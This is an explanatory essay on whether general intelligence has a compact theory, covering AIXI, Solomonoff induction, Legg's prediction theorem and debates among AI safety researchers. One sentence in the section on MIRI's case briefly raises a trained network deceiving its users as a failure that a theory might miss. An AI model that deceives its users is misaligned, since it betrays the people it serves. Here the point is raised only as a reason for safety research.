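# Whether general intelligence admits a compact theory

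## What would a compact theory of general intelligence explain?

General intelligence is the ability to perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have it, and several companies are trying to build machines that match or exceed them. Scientists have no agreed theory of it. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* that people know the rough shape of the concept but not how it works in detail. He compared it with energy at the start of the industrial revolution, when engineers were already using energy but physicists could not yet define it. The concept of intelligence may become precise in the same way.

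Some researchers hope for more than a precise concept of general intelligence. They expect a compact theory, one much shorter than the thing it describes that still predicts what matters about it, as Newton's three laws do for moving bodies. Others expect thinking to be a large collection of special-purpose tricks that can't be summarized much more briefly. The disagreement matters in practice because some plans for making powerful AI safe depend on having the theory first.

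### Networks, training and alignment

Much of the dispute now concerns neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. A neural network takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and processes them in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The final output represents, for example, a label or the next word. A large network has billions of weights, which normally stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

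Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights, runs examples through the network and scores the outputs with a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are poor. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the procedure moves every weight slightly that way, over and over. This is gradient descent, and in its basic form the learning rule fits on one line:

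new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) name four ingredients of such a system: the architecture (the layout of the calculation), the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four and record every weight and activation. The paper argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity.

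A trained network comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply one by translating the network's calculations into algorithms that people can follow. Its basic unit is the feature, roughly a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a name having occurred before. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of the calculation responsible for a given task. One much-studied circuit completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". Some of its parts detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the other name, Ann, to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) ranks this among the field's strongest evidence, though the task is narrow.

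Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and to keep doing so if it becomes more capable than they are. Much of the practical work is training, testing and monitoring existing systems. Theory-first alignment is the view that such work will not be enough, and that people need a principled theory before they can make superhuman AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, pursued a well-known programme of this sort on the mathematics of ideal reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

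### How short is compact?

Description length gives the word "compact" a measurable meaning. Take two strings of 32 characters:

abababababababababababababababab

4c1j5b2p0cv4w1x8rx2y39umgw5q85s7

The instruction "Write ab 16 times" reproduces the first string. For the second, there seems to be no shorter method than writing it out. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so it is low for the first string and apparently high for the second. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language will run in another if someone adds an interpreter. For large enough objects, that amount is negligible.

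A scientific theory rarely reproduces its object exactly, though, and does not need to. The physics of gases relates pressure to temperature and volume without tracking a single molecule. So a measure of theories has to count what a theory gets wrong or leaves out, as well as how long it is. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, do this for explanations of neural networks. They use the principle of minimum description length, which splits the cost in two:

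total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network from it

Explanations of a neural network range between two useless extremes. One is the statement "it is a mathematical function", which is very short and true of every network, so corrections must supply everything specific to the network being explained. The other is a full list of the weights, which needs no corrections but is no shorter than the network itself. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the error they will tolerate, then look for the shortest explanation within it.

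That does not specify whether the error is in predicting a network's outputs or in describing the steps that lead to them. An explanation can match the outputs and still misdescribe the steps, so Gauderis and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to behaviour from faithfulness to mechanism. They also accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the goals, background and computing power of whoever has to use it. Kolmogorov's measure doesn't depend on the user, so a ten-line program counts as short even if it would take billions of years to run. This matters for the study of intelligence because a famous candidate for a compact theory can be defined in a few lines, but no computer can run it.

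### Four things a theory could be about

The candidate is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It builds on Solomonoff induction, a formal ideal of prediction that favours short programs, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, use it as an example of the belief that intelligence has one universal form. They also discuss the related score that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed for any agent π:

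Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, w is the weight given to that environment, and the sum runs over all the environments under consideration.

AIXI is a theory of ideal reasoning. It describes what a perfect reasoner with unlimited resources would do, not what any real machine does. A theory of intelligence might instead explain the learning process, predicting how weights change during training and what overall properties result. It might explain the contents of a trained network, including its features and circuits and how they combine. Or it might explain behaviour, predicting what capable systems do regardless of what goes on inside them.

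Simon and colleagues mainly want to explain the learning process. They call the theory they foresee learning mechanics, and they want it to predict coarse statistics of training and of trained networks from first principles. They leave the detailed structure of networks largely to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will become the biology of the subject while learning mechanics becomes its physics.

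A short description of one of these objects need not yield a short description of another. Suppose an engineer trains a network to recall the phone numbers of a million people, in a country that assigns numbers at random. The learning rule still fits on one line. The behaviour is also easy to describe to anyone who has the directory, since the network returns the listed number for any name it is given. But the contents have no short description, because the weights have to store the whole directory in some form, and a random directory, like the second string above, can't be compressed.

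Addition can have a compact theory even if a network that adds does not. Schoolchildren learn a brief procedure for adding numbers of any length, and a network might run that procedure. It might instead combine hundreds of heuristics, narrow rules that each work only on some inputs, such as one for the last digit and another for the rough size of the total. A network that reaches the right answer this way, with no single procedure behind it, is a bag of heuristics. On the sums it gets right, its outputs are the same as if it had run the procedure. Ngo suggested to Filan that memorised heuristics can be enough in a narrow domain, while long time horizons, varied environments or scarce data call for something that gets "more out of less". If so, general systems should be less like bags of heuristics than narrow ones, though Ngo offered this as an intuition and it leaves open how much less.

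The psychologist Robert Abelson (1981) argued in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* that trying to understand thought through the formal analysis of language is like trying to understand baseball through the physics of an idealised bat hitting an idealised ball. The physics is exact and covers every possible trajectory, but nobody could work out from it what an inning is or what it means to win the World Series. Learning mechanics could have the same limitation, giving a good account of how weights change but explaining very little about what a given network has learned.

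### Existence, discovery and use

People who argue about compact theories often fail to separate the claims that such a theory exists, that people can find it, and that it would help with safety. Oldenburg and colleagues separate existence from discovery in their account of intelligence realism, the view that intelligence is a single universal capacity. They add that a researcher can accept only part of this view. For example, a researcher might believe in one universal process and still test AI systems domain by domain, because no universal measure is feasible yet.

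A string of digits can have a short description that is impractical to find. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that turns a secret key into digits that look random. Anyone with the program and the key can describe a billion of those digits in a few lines. If the generator is good, someone who sees only the digits has no practical way to recover that description. A compact theory of intelligence could be similarly hard to find, and decades of failure to find one would then be only weak evidence that none exists.

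Some sceptics doubt that the theory exists, while others doubt that it would help. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate over MIRI's research, contrasts one of each. Ngo, who in 2018 described the optimistic mindset as treating intelligence as more like momentum than like fitness, seems to doubt that a mathematical theory of agents embedded in their world exists. Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, seems to doubt that having one would help anybody align an AI.

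Shah's argument is about levels of abstraction. A programmer can ignore transistors because the theory of transistors is precise enough to support a chip design, which supports an operating system, which supports the program. Imprecise theories cannot support several levels in this way. If theories of rationality will always be imprecise, and real AI systems sit two or more levels above them, then engineers cannot build those systems from the theories. The wiki adds that even a precise theory may not explain much about systems that were not built from it, such as today's large networks, which come out of training.

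MIRI's case requires less of a theory than Shah's argument assumes. MIRI argues that a basic understanding of, say, counterfactual reasoning would make the first general AI systems easier to understand overall, which would help people deal with deception and other failures. Simon and colleagues also cite safety, arguing that governments struggle to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe and that a theory of learning could give interpretability firmer foundations. These hopes are reasonable, but fulfilling them would not be nearly enough to make a system safe, because a theory might predict a network's average error to three decimal places without showing that the network would deceive its users.

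### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers were having a version of this argument decades before large language models existed. In 1981, Abelson published the idea that people divide into "neats", who want things orderly and predictable, and "scruffies", who take life as it comes. He credited the idea to a colleague he didn't name, Roger Schank, who worked with him at Yale.

*AI, Neat and Scruffy* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) presents John McCarthy of Stanford as the most identifiable neat. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to reduce intelligent action to axioms and logical relations. Schank and Abelson wanted programs that could rephrase newspaper reports or make up stories. They built them around structures such as scripts, which are stereotyped sequences of events like a visit to a restaurant. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected that Schank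 had not shown the scheme to be more than "a collection of heuristics that happen to work" on certain kinds of example. Abelson admitted to some looseness. One program would have accepted a restaurant script in which the customer eats the check and hands the food to the cashier.

Abelson's reply was that neat theories tend to succeed in small areas and then stall. Anthropologists had found that a few components, such as sex and generation, captured the kinship terms of many societies precisely. They hoped to analyse culture at large in the same way, and found that outside kinship terms and pronouns almost nothing was so orderly. Rational decision theory had failed as an account of how people choose, because experimental subjects kept violating it. (That failure concerns behaviour. It leaves the theory standing as a candidate account of ideal reasoning.)

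Other scruffies claimed that the mind itself is messy. Schank (1996), in *Information Is Surprises*, called it a "hodge-podge" of oddball things and remarked that "AI isn't physics". Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had come to a similar view partly through engineering. In the 1960s Minsky and Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could see. One researcher tried to find the edges of objects, but edges were often hidden or faint, or belonged to a decoration on the surface. Another tried to classify surfaces by texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. The team concluded that no single method would ever be good enough and that it would have to combine several. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, extended this lesson to people, arguing that the brain runs on hundreds or thousands of principles and that psychologists who look for a handful suffer from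 "physics envy". His anatomical evidence was that a brain has hundreds of parts that do different things, and that evolution added many of them to patch the faults of earlier ones.

This is decent evidence about what a brain contains, but much weaker evidence against every kind of compact theory. Minsky himself attributes the brain's messiness to natural selection, which can be stated very briefly.

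Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, recommended systems that combine formal methods with rougher ones, rather than relying on the scruffy approach alone. *Pluralizing Logics*, a historical study, describes several researchers of the 1970s and 1980s who had tried to bring the two camps together. But Minsky scorned the idea that a network with little built-in structure could learn to do everything, and judged the networks of the day incapable of parsing sentences or reasoning towards goals. Schank likewise warned against waiting for a "magic bullet" and expected that people would have to put in the facts a machine needed, carefully fitting each to the rest.

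Both were too pessimistic about learning. Networks trained by variants of the one-line rule above have picked up grammar, facts and much else from raw text, and Simon and colleagues report that they outperform humans on a wide array of tasks. The neats deserve only part of the credit, since engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. The success of a simple learning rule also does not settle what the trained networks contain. They may yet turn out to contain something like Minsky's thousands of principles.

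## Why do some expect such a theory and others expect none?

A few mathematical results bear on whether a compact theory of intelligence is possible, including Legg's theorem on how complex a powerful predictor must be. Most of the debate, though, has been about what kind of thing intelligence is, and both sides rely heavily on comparisons with physics, biology and mathematics.

### Momentum or fitness?

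The best-known comparison, which Ngo drew in 2018, is between momentum and evolutionary fitness. Both are useful for describing the world, but only momentum has a simple equation, mass times velocity, from which physicists can prove further results. No biologist can write down an equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. A thick coat helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and the size of the effect depends partly on the animal's diet and predators. Ngo argued that more research won't produce such an equation, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings.

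Ngo called the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People with this mindset find it natural to think that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence in general, or that there is one ideal decision theory. Ngo rejected AIXI as such a framework for the same reason he would reject physics as a simple and powerful description of biology.

Ngo's main reason for doubt was that intelligence has looked messy wherever anyone has examined it, in humans, animals and neural networks. One objection is that people cope with many domains their ancestors never met, which suggests something general underneath. Ngo replied that animals can also be fit in environments that are new to them, and this doesn't make fitness easy to formalise. His reply addresses the objection but adds no support for his own view, and he said he was mainly explaining his position,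 not justifying it.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of learning, objected that fitness is quite easy to define, roughly as the number of descendants an organism can expect to have, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Ngo answered that such a definition explains how to measure fitness but not how it arises from an organism's traits. Both points are correct. The theory of natural selection is short even though a full account of why one finch outbreeds another would be long. So someone who agrees that intelligence is like fitness could still expect a compact theory of the process that produces intelligence.

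Ngo later restated his view in a form he came to prefer, in a discussion with Abram Demski of MIRI. He now separated the claim that intelligence is intelligible, meaning that the best description of how it works will be fairly lawlike, from the claim that it stays well defined in the limit, so that "perfect rationality" means something. A concept can be useful in ordinary cases and break down at the extreme. Biologists can say a lot about fitness, but "perfect fitness" seems to mean nothing, even for an imaginary organism that lives for ever and has endless offspring. Ngo's complaint was that work on AIXI and on ideal decision theory studies the extreme. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining very high speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining perfect organisms. (He allowed that Malthus, who reasoned about population growth in the long run, might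 be a counterexample.)

This version is more compatible with the optimists' view than the original was, because it casts doubt on theories of ideal reasoning but leaves room for a compact theory of how real minds learn or behave.

Demski argued that whether rationality is more like momentum or fitness matters much less than Ngo supposed. Demski thinks it is closer to fitness and wants a theory of it anyway. Biologists who could not write a fitness equation still had good reason to want the theory of evolution, since it explained otherwise puzzling similarities between species. The concept of fitness also underlies the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for their relatives. Shah, whose argument about levels of abstraction requires precise theories, was not persuaded. He thought the general idea of natural selection would have done little for medicine or biology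 without the precise mathematics that came with it.

Demski also denied that MIRI's research is mainly about the limit. Logical induction, for example, is MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Only a reasoner with limited computing power needs such a method, because an unlimited one would already know the answers. Demski described the approach as starting from idealised rationality and trying to drag it down to earth. Ngo replied that this is a bad place to start if the ideal is incoherent. Demski thought the ideal had already proved useful, because probability theory and expected values help statisticians and gamblers who fall far short of it.

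Demski's position shows that a person can reject the momentum picture and still value foundational research, but it is not evidence that the research will succeed. Demski assumes that there is an undiscovered theory of minds, something like the theory of evolution, and this seems likely mainly because of the analogy with biology.

### Should Occam's razor apply to minds?

Kosoy gave a positive argument for a simple theory. Occam's razor favors simpler explanations, but people do not expect everything to have a simple explanation. They expect a simple theory of fundamental physics but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy attributes the difference to physics being unique and fundamental, while Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all the planets in the universe. Even so, a fairly simple theory of planets could cover which continental shapes are possible and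 which are likely.

In this argument, individual minds are like Africa. A human brain is shaped by its biological hardware, its ancestors' environment, its particular goals and many evolutionary accidents. A theory of intelligence would describe the whole space of possible minds. Kosoy expects that theory to be simple because rationality is in some sense even more fundamental than physics. People need its rules for forming correct beliefs to discover the correct physics.

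Ngo found this somewhat persuasive, but replied that being able to understand physics does not make intelligence simple. Mathematics can completely analyse tic-tac-toe, and it is far more complicated than the game. He expected Kosoy to find this unsatisfying, but it is a good reply. We need reasoning to discover physics, but physics comes first when we explain reasoning, because reasoners are made of matter. Kosoy does not show why something that comes first in discovery should therefore be simple.

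The point about Africa still holds, though. Both Ngo and Minsky cite the messiness of brains, but this is weak evidence against a compact theory of minds in general, since individual minds would be messy even if such a theory existed. The theory might still be of little use to people who have to deal with one particular mind, just as planetary physics can't replace a chart of the African coast.

Another participant in the debate objected that good algorithms can be messy even when the problem is simple and exactly defined. The example was multiplying two matrices, which are n-by-n grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Researchers had found methods that take about n^2.8 steps and then about n^2.4, but the faster methods were much more complicated. If intelligence is similar, better minds will have longer descriptions.

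Kosoy replied that mathematicians could hope to understand the situation in either of two cases. In the first, there is a best possible exponent, a method that reaches it (or comes as close as anyone likes) and a proof that nothing beats it, all simple enough for people to find and follow. In the second, the methods become more complicated without limit as they approach the best exponent, and mathematicians might be able to prove that. Likewise, there could be a fairly simple and effective algorithm for intelligence, or an endless series of ever more powerful and complicated ones that are very hard to find. In either case, Kosoy expects a theory that would define intelligence and predict how it depends on the length of a program and the computing power available.

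Defining intelligence would be a large part of the work, because researchers have no agreed definition of the kind they have for matrix multiplication, from which they could start proving theorems.

Ngo also suggested an abstract theory of intelligence might be true but contain little of interest. The theory of evolution may imply that sexual species adapt faster to new environments, but it won't help anyone build a better bird. A similar theory of intelligence might imply only that agents with more computing power do better in unfamiliar situations. Kosoy agreed that a mathematical model of birds would be much messier than a model of evolution, but thought birds were the wrong comparison for a machine that people design from scratch.

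Kosoy preferred the comparison with cryptography. People had used codes since ancient times with almost no theory, and a sceptic in the 1960s could have called the field too messy to theorise about. Cryptographers can now reduce the security of many different systems to a few well-studied conjectures, so a messy-looking practice can turn out to have a compact theory. But the anthropologists who hoped to extend their analysis of kinship terms to the whole of culture were disappointed, and neither case indicates whether intelligence has a compact theory. Today's networks also resemble birds in one important way, since nobody designs their contents.

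### Does mathematics leave minds any choice?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis gave a more specific reason for optimism, which is that mathematics leaves some capacities very little room to vary. A system is Turing-complete if, with enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run. A system either has this property or lacks it, and even one that narrowly lacks it cannot do everything a Turing-complete system can. Similarly, anyone who wants degrees of belief to meet a few simple conditions, such as giving the same answer by every valid line of reasoning, ends up with the standard rules of probability.

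Ruthenis thinks that general intelligence is a capacity of this kind. An agent is part of a world too large for it to model in full, so it has to work with summaries, such as a ball instead of its particles or a market instead of its traders. Each level of summary has its own rules, and the agent can't know the next level's rules in advance. It therefore must be able to model anything, and to plan with whatever model it has just made.

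Ruthenis identifies general intelligence with the planning ability. Suppose a woman loses all memory of tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to prepare for a few games against a machine that moves at random. She will win easily without needing trial and error. She can work out from the rules that the centre square is a good one to take.

One critic, in an exchange with Ruthenis, accepted the comparison with Turing-completeness but drew the opposite conclusion from it. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Even Rule 110, in which a row of cells turn on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours, reaches it. Beyond that point, improvement comes from more memory and better programs, and knowing that a machine is Turing-complete does not help anyone find those programs. Cognition might be the same, in which case some neural networks may have crossed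 the relevant threshold by 1995. The critic added that AIXI plans with every computable model, but that bounded approximations to it have not brought anything like a corresponding gain in performance. On this view, humans outperform other animals because language and culture let them accumulate good concepts over many generations.

Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite, and that language would be useless to a creature whose planning could not handle newly invented concepts. Ruthenis also argued that if humans had no universal capacity, they should find some animals' successful behaviour permanently incomprehensible, but humans always seem able to work it out. The critic replied that animals and the universe did start out incomprehensible, and became less so through centuries of accumulated work. The two made little more progress, and Ruthenis suggested that they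 would need mathematical models and experiments to go further.

The critic's argument is stronger. Turing-completeness and the rules of probability both ignore the resources computing requires, and real minds differ above all in what they can do with limited time, memory and data. Nobody has proved a comparable result about planning with new concepts, so the claim that there is only one way to do it rests on analogy.

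Even if Ruthenis is right, the compact part of a mind could be small. Ruthenis holds that the general algorithm is useful only on top of a complicated model of the world and a large stock of heuristics, and that this is why early AI researchers did not discover it. A theory of the algorithm would not describe that model or those heuristics. Ruthenis also calls general intelligence a "heuristics generator", and a sceptic could accept the phrase, since people seem to master a new skill by developing specialised brain circuits for it.

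Ruthenis's case also drew on large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. The models could use a nonsense word correctly in a sum after being told that it equals −1. Ruthenis thought this was a trick they had learned in training, and that the same kind of trick, repeated at higher levels of abstraction, explained everything else they did. Part of the evidence was that, as of 2023, they had produced no scientific breakthroughs. AI systems have since found new results in mathematics. Ruthenis could respond that these systems have crossed the threshold, or that proving theorems doesn't require crossing it. Either response would be hard to check, because Ruthenis also holds that a weak general intelligence is very hard to distinguish from an advanced collection of heuristics.

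### Is understanding thought an endless task?

Kaarel Hänni's *An Advent of Thought* (2025), a series of notes on thinking and alignment, contains a more radical doubt. Hänni argues that people will never come close to a complete answer to "How does thinking work?", just as they will never come close to completing mathematics. An endeavour is infinite, in Hänni's sense, if after any finite amount of progress the important work still to do exceeds the important work already done. An unlimited supply of tasks is not enough. Suppose the tasks in some field have these values:

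1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …

If the items on an endless list shrink in importance quickly enough, a researcher who works through them in order never finishes but soon has almost all of the total importance. Hänni believes that the importance of what remains in mathematics does not shrink like this.

The argument then holds that if any one of mathematics, thinking and technology is infinite, all three are. If mathematics is infinite, so is the question of how to do it, because a concept such as a vector space is a tool for mathematicians as well as an object of study. If that question is infinite, so is the question of how to think, because mathematical thinking is too similar to other thinking for one to be infinitely easier to improve than the other. Methods of thinking are a kind of technology, so technology is infinite as well. And technology resembles mathematics so closely, and depends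 on it so much, that if technology is infinite, mathematics is too.

The steps are plausible but not rigorous. Hänni admits to giving little justification for the claim that mathematics is infinite, and leaves open how to measure importance, which is a serious gap because the answer depends on what people want. Mathematics is finite for someone who only wants a proof of one theorem. Similarly, a theory might predict the few things about minds that matter to its users while leaving an endless amount unexplained.

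An endless subject can also have short foundations. Almost all of modern mathematics follows from the axioms of set theory, which fit on a page. Hänni replies in the note *general intelligence is not that definite* that specifying a thing is much easier than understanding it. A cube is easy to specify, but it takes some thought to see that its 24 rotations correspond to the 24 ways of rearranging its four long diagonals. Someone with a complete list of a neural network's weights has specified the network but may understand nothing about it. The gap between specifying and understanding is especially wide for things that keep rebuilding themselves, as human thought does whenever someone invents a useful word or a better scientific method.

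Hänni therefore rejects the idea that it is illuminating to call real minds approximations to AIXI or Solomonoff induction. An "approximate universal prediction algorithm" might forecast the weather through creatures who evolve, develop language, discover physics, invent computers and write a good weather simulation. Calling this an approximation would leave out nearly everything that made the forecast possible.

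Hänni also argues against hoping for a system with a fixed, well-understood structure that only has to learn content. If such a system cannot reorganise its own thinking, Hänni argues, it will fail to prove any interesting theorem with less computing power than would fill the galaxy. If it can, people who understand the original structure will not understand what the system has become. This argument is more persuasive as a warning than as a proof, and Hänni is unsure whether it rules out every such system. Hänni typically puts at least 85 per cent on each claim in the series, but warns that the claims are, to a large extent, either all true or all false. Hänni concedes that being good at things seems to have a certain unity, which does not fit easily with the view that thinking is an open-ended collection of very different structures.

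Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that there are endless concepts and thinking strategies to learn, but argues that the genome builds a finite, understandable learning algorithm into the human brain, and that this algorithm can find the rest. There may be no single best version of it, because some settings, such as how often a learner should see a pattern before expecting it again or how long it should keep a memory, depend on the environment. Byrnes thinks this hardly matters, because a wide range of settings would work. AlphaZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself, was far better than any human even though nobody had found its ideal settings. If ideal settings had halved the 40 million practice games it needed, they would have saved about 12 hours.

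Hänni replied that intelligence should be judged by how quickly it finds things, since a program that checks every possible string of symbols will also find every proof eventually. Evolution has barely managed to produce a wheel, so it is unlikely to have given newborns anything close to the best way of doing mathematics. Hänni expects a newborn's learning machinery to be complicated already. People also acquire new ways of learning as they grow up, above all language, so Hänni sees no reason to single out the machinery present at birth as the human learning algorithm. Knowing that machinery might be like knowing the laws of physics, which can give rise to stars and living things but are, on their own, a very unsatisfying explanation of how stars form or life evolves.

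Hänni granted that building a synthetic copy of a newborn's mind is almost certainly a finite problem, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Byrnes wants an account of the learning process good enough to build such a mind, while Hänni is asking about everything that thinking goes on to become. Every child is evidence for part of Byrnes's view, since a finite brain at birth is enough, in the right surroundings, to produce general intelligence, but the claim that people could read and understand the algorithm is a prediction. Whether learning rules are simple depends on evidence about brains and networks, which neither offered here.

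### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to rival ideas of what intelligence is. In their classification, realists believe in one universal process that different systems approximate more or less well, while pluralists believe in many processes with no common measure. Pluralists think each process makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that it is a mistake to ask whether an octopus is more intelligent than a crow.

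Pluralists can accept that mathematics describes intelligent behaviour, but they deny that the descriptions will merge into a single theory. A thorough pluralist could therefore accept a compact theory of navigation in ants and another of planning in humans, and still expect no compact theory of general intelligence.

A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists answer that ants and humans both approximately solve the same abstract problem of planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that this problem exists only in the analyst's mind, and that different creatures in different places face different problems.

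The usefulness of the shared description might resolve this, though more facts about ants would not. If a theory of path planning correctly predicted new facts about both ants and people, it would be hard to dismiss as something analysts had read into the behaviour. Realists also point out that physics has universal laws even though what emerges from them is varied. Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralists regard this argument as assuming what is in dispute, that intelligence has universal building blocks as matter does.

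Pluralism also has a problem. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from any other. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that pluralists ask about other properties instead, such as how dangerous one system is to another.

Oldenburg and colleagues borrow the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a researcher's framework affects what counts as evidence. Language models improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power. Realists see this as a sign that the models are converging on a universal algorithm, while pluralists see it as a sign that developers have become good at optimising for their own tests. This account fits part of the debate, but Byrnes and Hänni also disagree about how complicated a newborn's learning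 machinery is, and Ruthenis and the critic disagree about what animals can do with new concepts. Experiments could help to answer both questions.

The people in the debate don't divide neatly into the two camps either. Kosoy and Ruthenis are realists on the central point, since both expect a single theory that covers all minds. Ngo doubts that "perfect rationality" means anything but accepts that one creature can be more intelligent than another. Hänni also accepts a rough overall scale of intelligence, which a strict pluralist would reject, but denies the realist claim that one definite process lies behind it.

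## Can mathematics show that no compact theory exists?

Several theorems limit what any learner can do. They rule out one attractive kind of compact theory of general intelligence, a short recipe for a computer program that would learn every pattern up to some high level of complexity. Sceptics sometimes cite the theorems as proof that no compact theory exists, but they are much weaker evidence against less ambitious theories.

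### Ideals that no computer can run

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting the next bit (0 or 1) of a sequence. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the sequence. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. Programs drop out when their output fails to match the bits observed so far. The total weight behind a string x is

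M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of this weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. A prediction's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the next bit, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of 1. The sequence never contradicts the 100-bit program, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−100), and the total loss never exceeds 100, even over a trillion predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives the more general guarantee that, for any sequence, the total loss of such a mixture exceeds that of any predictor it includes by at most a fixed amount.

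No computer can carry out the sum that defines M(x). Some programs run for ever without producing another bit, and no general procedure can identify them all, so a computer cannot always determine whether a program that is still running will eventually add to the sum.

AIXI chooses actions by applying the same weights to the programs that could be producing its observations and rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) offered AIXI partly as a general definition of problems such as driving a car. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver has to solve. Hutter also constructed a computable version that does at least as well, by Hutter's measure, as any agent with a program of l bits and t steps of computing time. It needs on the order of t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10^301 for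 programs of only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

Ngo compared AIXI to physics as a description of biology because AIXI relies on this brute force. AIXI's definition does not show which concepts or shortcuts let a mind with limited computing power do well. Ngo's complaint is fair if the aim is to explain real minds. AIXI might still be a compact theory of ideal reasoning, though Hutter later helped find problems with it in that role too.

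The problems arise because a program's length depends on the programming language. This matters little for prediction in the long run, since changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable way of behaving, such as sitting still, there is a language in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that doing anything else will bring it zero reward forever. While AIXI sits still, its observations fit this belief as well as they fit the truth, so it never discovers its mistake. It will move only if it expects almost no reward from sitting still.

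The Legg–Hutter intelligence score has the same weakness, because its weights also depend on a choice of language. An AIXI built on one language can score close to the minimum under another, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum under a suitably chosen language. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they noted that adding a drive to explore would reduce the problem. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant raised the separate objection that AIXI stands outside its environment and has to be larger than it, whereas real agents are small parts of the world they reason about.

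### Every predictor has a blind spot

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a short computable method cannot come close to Solomonoff's ideal, at least if it has to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Legg defined a predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. The result holds even for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data.

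By this generous standard, very short predictors can learn some very complicated sequences. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. Every computable sequence also has a predictor that is hardly longer than the shortest program for generating it, because the predictor can run that program. But this doesn't mean that one short predictor can learn them all.

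For every predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess the last bit it saw. The first bit is then 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, which makes the second bit 0. The sequence continues to alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

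That sequence is easy to predict. Another tiny program, Switcher, gets every bit right by guessing 1 first and then the opposite of the last bit. But Switcher gets every bit wrong on 0, 0, 0, 0, which Repeater predicts perfectly. A third program, Chooser, combines the two by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, or Repeater if they are tied. Chooser learns both sequences, but it is a longer program and there are still sequences it fails to predict.

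| Predictor | Rule | Sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeater | Guess 0, then repeat the last bit | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
| Switcher | Guess 1, then guess the opposite of the last bit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| Chooser | Follow whichever of the two has made fewer mistakes | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … |

Guessing at random does not avoid this problem. If a predictor gives probabilities, the construction picks whichever bit the predictor assigned the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than chance.

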